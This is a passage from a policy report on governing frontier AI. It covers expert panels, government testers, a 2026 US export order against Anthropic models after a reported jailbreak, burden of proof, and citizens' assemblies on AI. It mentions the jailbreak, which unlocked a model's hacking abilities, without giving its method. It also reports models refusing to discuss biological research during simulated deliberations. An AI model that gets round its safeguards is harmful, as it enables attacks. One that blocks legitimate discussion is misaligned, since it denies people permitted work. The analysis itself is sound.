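Article 90 says the Commission "may" use its powers, so it doesn't have to act. The Act's preamble goes further, saying that alerts will "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (Mishcon de Reya, *Recital 163*), but a preamble doesn't bind officials as an article does. The AI Office must give reasons if it refuses the panel's request for documents, but the regulation doesn't require reasons for closing an alert. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal business secrets or harm the EU's strategic interests, but it is unclear from the regulation whether alerts count as opinions. Officials might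 therefore close an alert about a popular model without the public hearing of it.

A duty to publish reasons would fix most of this. The Commission would still decide, as British ministers did when they rejected SAGE's advice on a short lockdown, but it would have to defend the decision as its own.

The panel has hardly any record to judge yet. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts during the year from August 2025, before it gained full investigative powers. The panel had no members for the first ten months of that year. The European Commission's page about the panel, updated on 5 November 2026, mentions no alert or opinion, though the panel may have sent a confidential alert. The page mentions a special meeting on 9 October about incidents in which people lost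 control of models, and about AI that improves itself.

The AI Office can start work without an alert. It sent its first formal demands for information on 29 August, less than a month after it gained the power to do so, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of the demands concerned safety and security, and the Commission has not named the developers that received them.

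### Testers who cannot say no

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, are government bodies that test frontier models themselves but do not license them. Both depend on developers' cooperation.

| | EU Scientific Panel | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| To whom does it answer? | Members serve in a personal capacity; the Commission can dismiss them for breaking the rules | British ministers | The Commerce Secretary, through a standards agency |
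| How does it get evidence? | Published work, hearings, and documents the Commission obtains | Its own tests, with developers' agreement | Its own tests, under voluntary agreements |
| What can it force? | A decision on each alert | Nothing | Nothing |
| What does it publish? | Opinions and members' interests, with exceptions for secrets | Research and some test results | Assessment reports, until the administration stopped them in June 2026 |

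Voluntary testing can still give officials very good evidence. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so its testers can see what a model can do. Companies might share less with a tester that could block their products.

But a body that nobody has to listen to depends on political favour. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because the White House was hostile to Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and appears to have more influence. It works closely with the national cybersecurity agency, and its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.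 These advantages could disappear with a change of government, and they don't let the public see whether ministers took the institute's advice.

Congress is considering a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's present role into law. A more ambitious draft would have CAISI license private auditors. Developers would have to hire an auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. A legal duty to publish the results of model reviews would probably do more for legitimacy than either change. Under an executive order from June 2026, companies may give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. CBS News reported that neither side has to publish the results or even say that a review took place.

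### Eighteen days in June

When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, it had expert testers but no set procedure for consulting them. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the episode began on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about an unrelated matter. They sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him, not just Anthropic's, but the next day the government acted only against Anthropic.

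News reports describe four kinds of evidence behind the order, of very uneven quality:

- Amazon's report, which Anthropic and some outside specialists have read.
- The government's own tests. A US official mentioned these to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), but the government has not published them.
- Findings by five other companies. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that they and Amazon had found a way to unlock the model's full hacking abilities, which Anthropic disputes.
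- A suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, said it was unclear what this was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it with the company.

The order would have been much easier to defend if officials had shown that the last two claims were true, because an attack already under way is a far better reason for haste than a laboratory demonstration. So far, the public has only reports from unnamed people.

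It is also unclear how much expert review took place. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before the shutdown, with little effect on the decision. It had more influence over the repair. The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had rejected Anthropic's first changes as inadequate. But Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true, since strong safeguards may still have a gap, but CAISI has published nothing that would let outsiders reconcile them. The Decoder noted that Katie Moussouris, the outside specialist who disagreed with the government, had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, and the public never heard from a reviewer whom neither side had picked.

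Officials also gave reasons that had little to do with the jailbreak. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the government's concerns had led to the controls. A person close to the company said it had never refused to fix anything. The NSA had wanted emergency controls even before the release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. A slow response can justify stepping in, because it leaves a danger in place for longer. But whether a company responded too slowly is a question about its conduct, which software experts can't settle by testing a model.

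The secrecy resulted partly from the legal tool that officials chose. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department normally uses such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese customers, and doesn't publish them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out that the department could still have explained what the threat was, what would remove it and whether other models posed the same threat.

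The Trump administration did not explain its decision to lift the export restrictions much better. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on 30 June that officials had evaluated the risks "now presented" by the models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded them. Anthropic had by then added a new filter and promised closer cooperation, but rival developers could not tell which of these mattered or what they would have to do in the same position.

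### Who has to prove what?

Suppose evaluators put the chance that a model would lead to a catastrophe at 5 per cent. The company may release the model if the government must show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, but not if the company must show that the chance is below 1 per cent. When the evidence falls between the two standards, the side with the burden of proof loses. Two proposals from autumn 2026, both from Anthropic or its chief executive, place that burden differently.

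In October Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (The Next Web, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, October 2026). Under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered this weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

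A court would have improved the handling of Fable 5. Officials would have had to show their evidence to a judge, who could have examined the secret parts in private and asked why they had singled out one company. But the phrase "imminent catastrophic risk" is a problem. If a judge took it to mean that a catastrophe was probably about to happen, the government would lose even if the chance of catastrophe were 40 per cent. Under the cut-off formula, that makes sense only if wrongly blocking a model is about as bad as a catastrophe. A judge who required only a real chance of catastrophe would be much more lenient, but the government would still have to show that the danger was imminent, and waiting for that proof may mean acting too late.

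Developers also hold most of the evidence. Requiring the government to prove its case is fair only if the government can see developers' internal tests and run its own. Anthropic, which had just lost its best products for 18 days, had an obvious interest in making such orders difficult to issue.

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes giving the government more power, through mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and the authority to block risky training. Blocking training could prevent harm that a later recall could not, such as the theft of a dangerous model. But officials can't test a model before it exists, so they would have to rely on forecasts and tests of earlier models. They could almost never use the power if they had to prove that the training would cause a catastrophe, but they could use it against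 any company they disliked if mere suspicion were enough.

Amodei also suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This partly avoids the problem, since nobody has to prove that a particular model is dangerous, and evaluators get time to study it. The delay holds developers back even when the model is safe, but only to a limited extent, and every developer can plan for it. Someone would still have to decide which models count as "much stronger".

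It seems reasonable to require more evidence from the developer before a release and more from the government afterwards. Before a release, the developer has the evidence and can postpone the launch while it gathers more. Once hospitals and software companies depend on a model, mistakenly withdrawing it hurts many people who had no part in the dispute.

### Could experts end an international limit?

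*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines an idea that would give an expert finding much greater force. If the NATO countries and China agreed to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, they would need a way to decide when to raise the cap. One option is to appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the cap only when the council approves.

The council might estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years with and without the cap. Finke gives several reasons why states might refuse to be bound by this estimate. One government might worry mainly about mass unemployment and another about AI systems escaping control. Governments might also accept the estimate but differ in how cautious they want to be. A state that expects such disagreements would see the council as a limit on its sovereignty and might not sign.

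The council would also face more outside pressure than advisers who only write reports, because its opinion would be worth billions of dollars. Companies that wanted the cap raised would have strong reasons to influence the council or to meet its conditions only on paper, while groups that wanted the cap to stay might resist even good evidence of safety.

Alternatively, the states could give the council a list of narrower problems, such as proving mathematically that a system meets stated safety requirements. Experts could agree about a proof much as the cryptographers did about Anthropic's attack on lattice encryption. The states would choose the list and so keep control of the value judgments. But researchers might solve every problem on the list without addressing the main danger, because nobody had thought of it when the states signed.

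None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke reviews specifies conditions that would end it entirely. Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for raising the cap. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. This arrangement gives experts less power than a council that makes the final decision, and states would probably find it easier to accept. It also postpones the hardest question, which is what those conditions should be, though people may know more by then.

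### Secret evidence and urgent decisions

A regulator that wants to explain its decisions may still be unable to publish the evidence, because a working exploit would help attackers and a developer's internal tests may contain trade secrets. Some decisions also can't wait for a panel to meet. Officials can use three remedies, each of which makes up for a weakness in the others.

Cleared reviewers are people who may see secret evidence and report on it without revealing it. The EU's rules already allow something like this. A few panel members can read a developer's documents through a secure system after promising to protect them, although the AI Office can refuse access if it foresees a security risk. CAISI can test models in classified settings. But the public has to trust reviewers whose evidence it cannot see, and has less reason to if the agency under review chose them. A better arrangement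 would draw reviewers from a list approved in advance by an independent body, and publish their conclusion, votes and any dissent even when the evidence stays secret.

Officials can publish much of the evidence later. Security researchers commonly report a flaw to the software's maker in private and publish the details after the repair. Officials could have done the same with Fable 5. According to Anthropic, the new filter stops the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, so describing the technique after 1 July would have carried much less risk, provided other developers had also had time to check their models. Later publication can't help people who lose access before then, but officials who know they will have to publish their reasons have a motive to find good ones. The law needs to set the publication date, because an agency that chooses its own can always find a reason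 to wait.

Because officials may need to act quickly, a legislature should agree limits on their powers before any emergency. Xiyue's idea of a short suspension that lapses unless officials publish their reasons could work in stages. Officials could suspend a model for three days on their own judgment. To extend the suspension, they would need cleared reviewers to confirm that the evidence supported it, and after two weeks they would also need a court's approval. They would have to justify the suspension more fully as they had more time to gather evidence. Under this scheme, reviewers would have had Amazon's report by June 15 and could have asked at once whether other models did the same things. If they had agreed with Anthropic that other models did, officials would have had to show some other danger or lift the order about two weeks earlier than they did.

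Officials and reviewers would also need to agree on what counts as serious. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Evaluators could apply such a scale within days. But the companies that would face the orders shouldn't decide what score justifies one.

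These limits would do little if officials could bypass them. The Commerce Department acted under a general export law that let it issue an order before explaining it, or without explaining it at all. A new procedure would have to replace that power for AI models, or at least apply whenever officials use it.

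## What happens when citizens deliberate about AI?

Somebody other than the developers has to decide how serious a jailbreak must be before officials may withdraw a model, and a panel of citizens chosen by lot is one option. Universities, companies and the European Commission have convened such panels on AI, but mostly to discuss everyday uses, such as chatbots and automated decisions about jobs or housing. The results are therefore better evidence of how citizens deliberate about AI than of how much danger they would accept from it.

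### Forty people in Lausanne

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, drawing up proposals on AI. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the process in unusual detail. The centre organised the assembly with the University of Geneva. Demoscan, an association that specialises in panels chosen by lot, designed and ran the meetings.

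The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each person got a letter with a link to a questionnaire about AI, and 734 people filled it in. Of these, 177 people, about 1 in 40 of those invited, were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers then held a weighted draw that gave people from groups with too few volunteers a better chance of selection. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement the same way.

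| | Survey respondents (734) | Willing to attend (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have a university-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud, where EPFL is | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Place themselves on the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The draw corrected well for education, reducing the share of graduates, who were more likely to volunteer. It did less to correct the political imbalance, partly because the group was so small. The right-wing share of 8.1 per cent was 3 of the 37 members who gave their position, so one more right-wing member would have brought it close to the share in the survey. Eight members came from Jura and only three from Neuchâtel, which has more than twice Jura's population.

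A weighted draw can correct only for traits the organisers measure and use. The members voted regularly in referendums, very few were unemployed, and most of their households had enough money. The draw also didn't balance members by their attitude to AI. If a population is evenly split between people who are relaxed about AI and people who are worried, and the relaxed ones are twice as likely to volunteer at every level of education, two-thirds of the volunteers will be relaxed. Weighting the draw by education won't change that. The organisers could have checked for this, because the questionnaire asked how people felt about AI. But they had no information about the 90 per cent who never replied, though they suspected that some of them felt they didn't know enough about AI.

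Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center gave the main introduction on the first day, covering the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, open models and Swiss projects. Members also questioned two members of parliament, one from the centre and one from the Greens. On the second day they heard from Salathé again and from Olga Baranova of the Swiss organisation CH++. They then identified eight groups of issues, reduced these to five on the third day, and wrote and voted on their proposals on the fourth. The 20 proposals included:

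- creating a federal office for AI and funding AI research over the long term;
- teaching people of all ages about AI, and spending more on sport, theatre and other activities that bring people together in person;
- taxing companies whose AI causes lasting job losses;
- labelling work made by humans, and letting authors refuse to have AI use their work;
- setting up an independent body to audit AI for ethical compliance, and a task force against AI-assisted cybercrime.

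The proposal on research funding named EPFL as an example recipient. EPFL had hosted the assembly, co-funded it with a foundation, and provided the main speaker. In the exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11 and reported a more favourable view of AI than they had at the start.

This doesn't prove that EPFL steered them. In the survey before the assembly, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies, so a panel briefed by somebody else might also have wanted to fund universities. Someone promoting AI would also be unlikely to ask for a new tax and an audit body. But the high rating for neutrality doesn't settle the matter, because people may not notice when a briefing has skilfully influenced them. The rating is good evidence that the members accepted the process, but much weaker evidence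 that they had good reason to. EPFL could have removed most of the doubt at very little cost by inviting an outside speaker on research funding.

EPFL had no power to carry out the proposals, but it promised to publicise them and look for ways to bring them into future debates.

### Before and after

The Swiss assembly had no control group, so nobody can say how much the four days changed members' views. Deliberative polls measure this better because they compare participants with similar people who did not take part. Suppose support for a rule rises from 40 to 55 per cent among participants and from 40 to 46 per cent in the comparison group, perhaps because of a scandal in the news. Taking part then accounts for about 9 of the participants' 15 points.

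In one such poll, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues asked people to deliberate about three uses of AI in public services: deciding where to settle refugees, placing unemployed people in a welfare-to-work programme, and making parole decisions. After learning about these cases, participants were more supportive overall of using AI in such decisions, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, a Stanford research centre on democracy. Earlier studies had found that people who know more about AI tend to support it more, but that may be because supporters read more about it. This poll had a control group, which makes it more likely that taking part caused the change.

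Meta's 2023 forum on generative AI was much larger. It involved 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, who discussed chatbots in 166 small groups, with a control group in each country. According to CDDRL, the questions included whether chatbots should seem human and whether users should be allowed to have romantic relationships with them. Participants left with a more positive view of AI's impact, especially those who had known little about it. The views of people who used AI and people who did not also became more similar.

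In October 2025 the same Stanford researchers held a poll on Colorado's AI law, which covered algorithms that help make decisions about things like jobs, healthcare and housing. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed consumers' rights and the legal duties of companies that build or use such algorithms. The control groups had 273 and 67 people respectively.

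With samples this size, if about half of each group favours a rule, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls is about 9 percentage points nationally and about 18 in Colorado. Comparing each person's answers before and after narrows these margins, but the Colorado sample could still be too small to detect a moderate change. The estimate is therefore least precise for the people who would have lived under the law. Colorado then replaced the law in 2026. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), companies using these algorithms no longer have to complete a lengthy impact assessment or adopt a detailed risk-management policy.

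A forum the following month covered AI agents, systems that plan and act for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* describes how 503 people in the United States and India deliberated online, with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks but remained cautious about medical and financial ones. They were open to riskier uses if the agent protected their privacy or needed their approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about cultural norms instead of guessing.

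Learning about AI seems to make people more favourable to it in general, but it doesn't make them favour every use. The agents forum suggests that many people's support depends on specific safeguards, which a survey wouldn't show if it only measured whether they like AI.

### Who asked, and what became of the answers?

Technology companies have sponsored many of these exercises. Malkin and Alnemr (2024), in *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects*, examined projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Meta's programme, the longest-running, began in 2022 with a forum on harassment in virtual reality that involved more than 6,000 people in 32 countries. After its forums on generative AI, Meta held one on AI-powered wearable devices, with a sample of 300 people in the United States and 250 in India (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *AI Wearables*).

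In 2023, OpenAI instead paid 10 teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to build prototypes for gathering public input on AI. Democracy Technologies' *Open AI's grant for deliberative processes* quotes the company describing the work as a complement to government regulation, not a substitute for it. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, who advised the programme, complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that it never led to anything close to what OpenAI's reach could support.

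Anthropic went further in one respect, by training a model on principles for its behaviour that came from members of the public. It gathered these principles from about 1,000 Americans in 2023, working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. In some areas the resulting model was less biased than the standard one. But Landemore points out that a small internal team wrote the new constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026, with input from outside experts and the model itself but not from the public.

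For one of its citizens' panels, the European Commission brought together about 150 people from all 27 member states over three weekends between September and November 2026 to discuss "democratic resilience". Interpreters let everyone speak their own language, 24 in all, according to Missions Publiques' *European Citizens' Panel on Democratic Resilience*. AI was one topic among many, alongside inequality, media literacy and crisis preparedness. The Brussels Times reported that the panel made 23 recommendations, and that those on technology were about reliable information, safer online spaces and media literacy. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work on democratic resilience, and Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said they "reinforce our commitment" to trust and safer online spaces. Neither statement identifies anything the Commission will do differently, but it received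 the recommendations only last month and may still make changes.

| Exercise | Who set the question? | What did the convener do with the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | EPFL chose the subject; members chose the issues | Published the proposals and undertook to publicise them |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | Meta, with Stanford | Published the results |
| OpenAI's grants, 2023 | OpenAI wrote the brief; ten teams tried out methods | Funded the prototypes |
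| Anthropic's public principles, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | Trained a test model; wrote its next constitution internally |
| Forum on AI agents, 2025 | The companies and Stanford | Published the findings and planned another forum |
| European panel, 2026 | The European Commission | Said the recommendations would inform its work |

Meta's account of the agents forum, *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, says the guiding questions were how people should use agents and where users see most value in them. It calls the forum a blueprint for further collaboration but doesn't mention any change to a product. In *Toward Representative AI Governance*, Kris Rose (2026), who worked on Meta's programme, admits that companies and governments treated many of the early exercises as "nice to have" and easily kept them apart from their main decisions. Rose strongly supports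 public participation and helped build one of the largest programmes, so this admission carries more weight than the same remark from an opponent.

Critics also object that sponsors frame the agenda, and the guiding questions for the agents forum support this objection. Someone who thinks companies should not release any agents yet could express caution about particular uses, but none of the questions was about release. A company can honestly ask about its own products, and it can act on the answers more easily than on a view about the whole industry. But the answers can at most help justify how the company designs its agents, not its decision to release them.

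Sponsors have tried to meet this objection by bringing in outsiders. For the agents forum, civil society groups and academics from both countries checked the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. This helps guard against slanted answers, but the sponsor may still be asking the wrong question. The Swiss organisers handled this better by setting only the subject and letting the members choose the issues. A sponsor with a narrower subject could similarly reserve a session for participants to add their own questions, and promise to publish and answer them.

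### Has anyone asked about frontier AI?

None of these exercises was designed to find out how large a risk of catastrophe from frontier AI people would accept, or what evidence of danger should stop a release. The public services and Colorado polls were about algorithms that make or support decisions about individuals. Meta asked how chatbots should treat their users. In the agents forum, "high-risk" meant agents that handle someone's money or health, not agents that copy themselves or hack into a power station. Requiring a user's approval before an agent makes a payment is a good rule, but an approval requirement doesn't protect anyone when the user wants the agent to carry out an attack.

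The Swiss assembly could have raised these dangers, since its members chose their own issues. Its questionnaire suggests that the public would have been interested. Among respondents, 63 per cent were very or extremely worried that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, slightly more than were worried about job losses. Preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21 per cent of their choices of priorities for Swiss policy, compared with 9 per cent for protecting workers. Yet the assembly chose work as one of its five issues, but not loss of control. The members came closest in the preamble to their report, where they asked for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions autonomously and warned that AI may be developing too fast for politics.

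The briefings may partly explain this. Salathé's introduction, as the organisers describe it, covered how AI works and what it needs but not how experts assess catastrophic risks. The task probably mattered too, because members had to write proposals for Swiss society and politicians. It is much easier to propose retraining for Swiss workers than a Swiss remedy for a dangerous model trained in California. If so, an open agenda isn't enough to get citizens to deliberate about frontier AI, and organisers have to ask about it directly and explain who could act on the answer.

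*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) directly asked the audience of a book talk at Harvard in March 2026, before and after the event, how likely an existential catastrophe from AI is and how high a priority it should be. But people who choose to attend a talk on a subject are even less typical than people who answer a letter, and listening to a talk is not deliberation. The Edinburgh Data and AI Exchange, held in spring 2026, had a similar limitation. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes it as a stakeholder assembly where 99 participants deliberated for a day. The Exchange's report called for a proper citizens' assembly.

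The lack of evidence limits how far anyone can rely on the successes so far. Xiyue may be right that assemblies can say how much risk a society will accept, but citizens who deliberate sensibly about chatbots can draw on their experience of them. An assembly on AI catastrophe would lack the concrete cases that seem to have helped people in the public services poll, because nobody has experienced such a catastrophe. Experts also disagree widely about how likely one is.

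### Do briefings change opinions too much?

In three exercises, the Swiss assembly, the public services poll and Meta's 2023 forum, participants ended up more favourable to AI. The results fit two explanations. Supporters of deliberation can say that information corrects exaggerated fears, while critics can say that the information tends to come from people who build or study AI for a living.

Control groups can't distinguish between them, because they only show the effect of the whole event compared with no event. That event includes the briefing, the experts, the discussion and the experience of being asked for your opinion by a famous university or company. Meta's forum tried to be balanced. Participants received arguments for and against each proposal and could question panels of experts who disagreed (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). But somebody still has to decide which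 arguments to include and how strongly to word them. A warning about privacy and a warning about mass unemployment are both arguments against a proposal, but they would probably have different effects on participants.

Organisers could test how much the briefing affects participants' opinions by varying it. With 166 groups, the forum could have given half of them a briefing written mainly by developers and the other half one written mainly by critics, and compared the results. If both halves ended up with similar opinions, the charge of steering would be much weaker. If they didn't, the sponsor could report the two results separately to show which conclusions depended on who wrote the briefing. This would cost little compared with the event itself. It would be harder for an assembly of 40, which usually has to reach a single set of proposals, but an assembly could let critics and supporters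 each choose half of the speakers.

### Can citizens judge the technical claims?

These exercises offer little direct evidence on this, because none asked participants to decide a technical question on which experts disagreed. But one of the Swiss proposals does contain a technical mistake. To prove that a human made a work, the members suggested a label backed by a tamper-proof digital signature, for example on a blockchain. Such a signature can show who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the signer generated it with AI. A specialist would have spotted the gap quickly, but the members had one day to draft, discuss and approve all their proposals. The French climate convention had lawyers and a standing panel of experts to catch mistakes like this.

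This is a weakness in the proposed mechanism, but the members' aim of telling human work from AI work is clear without it. Participants in the agents forum likewise needed no computer science to distinguish an agent that books a table from one that moves their savings. So the objection counts strongly against asking citizens to design technical measures unaided, but much less against asking them what those measures should achieve. A panel could submit its draft to specialists, who would report publicly which proposals won't work and why. The panel would then vote on a final version. The specialists should not be able to delete proposals, since they may call a proposal unworkable when they really think it undesirable.

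Deliberation is harder for frontier AI because citizens who want to say how cautious evaluators should be need some idea of how often tests miss a danger, and even experts don't know this well. Organizers could reasonably give participants the competing estimates and ask how much caution they would want under each, so that their answers would remain useful when the estimates changed.

### When AI runs the discussion

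Software moderated Meta's forum and the forum on agents. Stanford's platform manages the queue of speakers, encourages quiet people to talk, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. Near the end, it helps the group write questions for the experts. Automated moderation makes large exercises affordable, and every group gets the same treatment, which human moderators can't guarantee. Carnegie Endowment (2026) hopes that AI tools will let far more people deliberate than the tens or hundreds in a typical mini-public.

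The platform's last task is the most sensitive because the wording of a question affects the answer. The control groups don't help here either, since their members didn't deliberate under any moderator. A fair test would assign some groups to the software and others to trained human moderators, then compare their questions and final opinions.

A more radical idea is to have AI agents deliberate on people's behalf. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. In their system, an AI agent interviews a person, then argues for that person's views in a discussion with other people's agents, while another AI system drafts the policy. The agents divided a budget among four priorities on an AI safety topic. For example, the priorities on AI and privacy included limits on government surveillance and consent for the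 use of personal data.

The researchers first ran 5,947 such discussions with simulated people. They measured each person's influence by how close the final budget was to the one that person wanted. The score was 100 minus half the sum of the differences between the two budgets. If someone wanted to divide the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group settled on 25 for each, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40, so the score is 80.

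Agents had more influence if their owners told them to write long messages, be less cooperative or state preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Anthropic's Claude, and less if they ran on a Mistral model. Telling an agent to argue more analytically made no clear difference. So influence depended partly on things unrelated to the merits of anyone's view. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, would have an advantage. Designers can remove some of these advantages by fixing the length of messages, rotating the order of speakers and giving everyone the same model. Stubbornness would be harder to deal with, and it gives people an advantage in human groups too.

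In a second experiment, 746 real people tried three ways of setting the budget: joining the discussion themselves, sending an agent, or giving their views to a single AI system that decided alone. Most preferred to take part themselves. Agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 per cent of the gap in fairness. If people had rated their satisfaction at 50 for the single system and 60 for taking part, they would have given agents about 57. But the other four participants in the "direct" discussion were AI agents playing citizens. The experiment therefore doesn't show how people would compare an agent with a conversation among real citizens, which might be more rewarding or more unpleasant. Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to amplify human input, not to replace it.

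In the first experiment, the researchers planned 6,000 discussions but had to drop 53 because the models refused to discuss biological research. This is worrying for anyone who wants to use such systems on frontier risks. The refusals were rare, and developers have good reasons for them, but a platform built on such models could stop citizens from discussing one of the gravest dangers of AI even if nobody had decided to exclude the topic.

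AI systems that summarise what people want may also distort it. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 frontier models with surveys from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, such as more secular ones. The models also tended to understate the differences between societies. A model that summarised a worldwide consultation could therefore omit the views that differ most from those in its own answers. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), which supports using AI in this way, concedes that parts of the approach have worked in carefully designed settings but do not yet work reliably across real ones. Human facilitators may be the safer choice when the subject is AI itself, because the companies that supply the models have an interest in the outcome. The Swiss members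 chose to deliberate without AI.

### A global assembly?

The people exposed to a dangerous model live everywhere, which has led to several proposals for deliberation on a world scale. In 2024 Tim Davies interviewed specialists and held workshops for a report, Davies, in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, on what form it could take. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) summarises the options, which include:

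- **Deliberative review**, in which regional panels of citizens comment on scientific reports or send delegates to summits.
- **An independent global assembly**, chosen by lot from many countries, with community assemblies that anyone can organise alongside it.
- **Distributed dialogue**, in which local partners hold discussions to a common plan and a global report combines the results.

Landemore proposes a process that starts quickly and adds depth in stages. It would begin with a consultation through AI chatbots, which about a billion people already use. Within months, this could produce a draft statement of what people want from AI. People would then deliberate with each other online to correct the draft, and national assemblies and finally a global one could replace it. She accepts that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. But governments and companies could keep citing it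 for years while the slower stages lacked funding. A fixed expiry date would reduce that risk.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, addresses the dangers of frontier AI more directly than the other proposals. Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, a situation in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player gives up if they expect the others to. Laboratories and governments might all prefer to slow down if they could be sure their rivals would too. Landemore and Tang argue that this assurance requires verification and a witness all sides trust. Evaluators hired by the laboratories to judge models against the laboratories' own limits can't serve as that witness for a rival government, so Landemore and Tang propose an assembly that represents humanity and is independent of both companies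 and states.

The US and Chinese governments might not trust an assembly of 1,000 randomly chosen people more than a technical inspectorate. Its members couldn't inspect a model themselves, so they would have to rely on evaluators, which would again raise the question of who chose the evaluators. An assembly seems more useful for the other problem Landemore and Tang identify, that laboratories currently set their own limits.

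DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, is sceptical of a global one because no public authority at that level could enforce its decisions. It prefers local and regional assemblies, which can influence a school system or a city's use of data. Rose mentions new ones in Snohomish and Utah in the United States. The case for local assemblies is strong for everyday uses of AI, but residents of Utah can't do much about a model trained abroad. For frontier AI, a local assembly would be as powerless as a global one and would include fewer of the people affected.

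Deliberative review seems the most practical first step, because it needs no new authority. The UN Panel and the AI Safety Report already publish every year, and a campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is pressing the UN to include citizens in its dialogue on AI governance. A few regional panels could read a draft report and answer questions that evidence can't settle, such as whether the summary should mention a disaster that most experts consider very unlikely. The report's writers would then publish their replies. The panels' role would be small, but no one has yet asked a mini-public about frontier risk and been required to respond to what it said.

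## Does public input change policy, and do people who took no part accept the result?

Most governments that want the public's views on AI hold an open consultation instead of convening a citizens' panel chosen by lot. Conveners of these panels have rarely shown that the results changed anything, and consultations have a similar record. This matters for normative legitimacy because having a say gives people a reason to accept a decision only if their input can affect it. Whether people who took no part accept the result is a question about perceived legitimacy.

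### Three calls for comment

In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three open consultations on AI. In 2023 Australia asked how it should support responsible AI. In early 2024 the United States asked about powerful open models, and Colombia asked for comments on a draft plan for adopting AI ethically.

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 510 | 326 | 73 |
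| Time allowed | 9 weeks | 5 weeks | 9 days |
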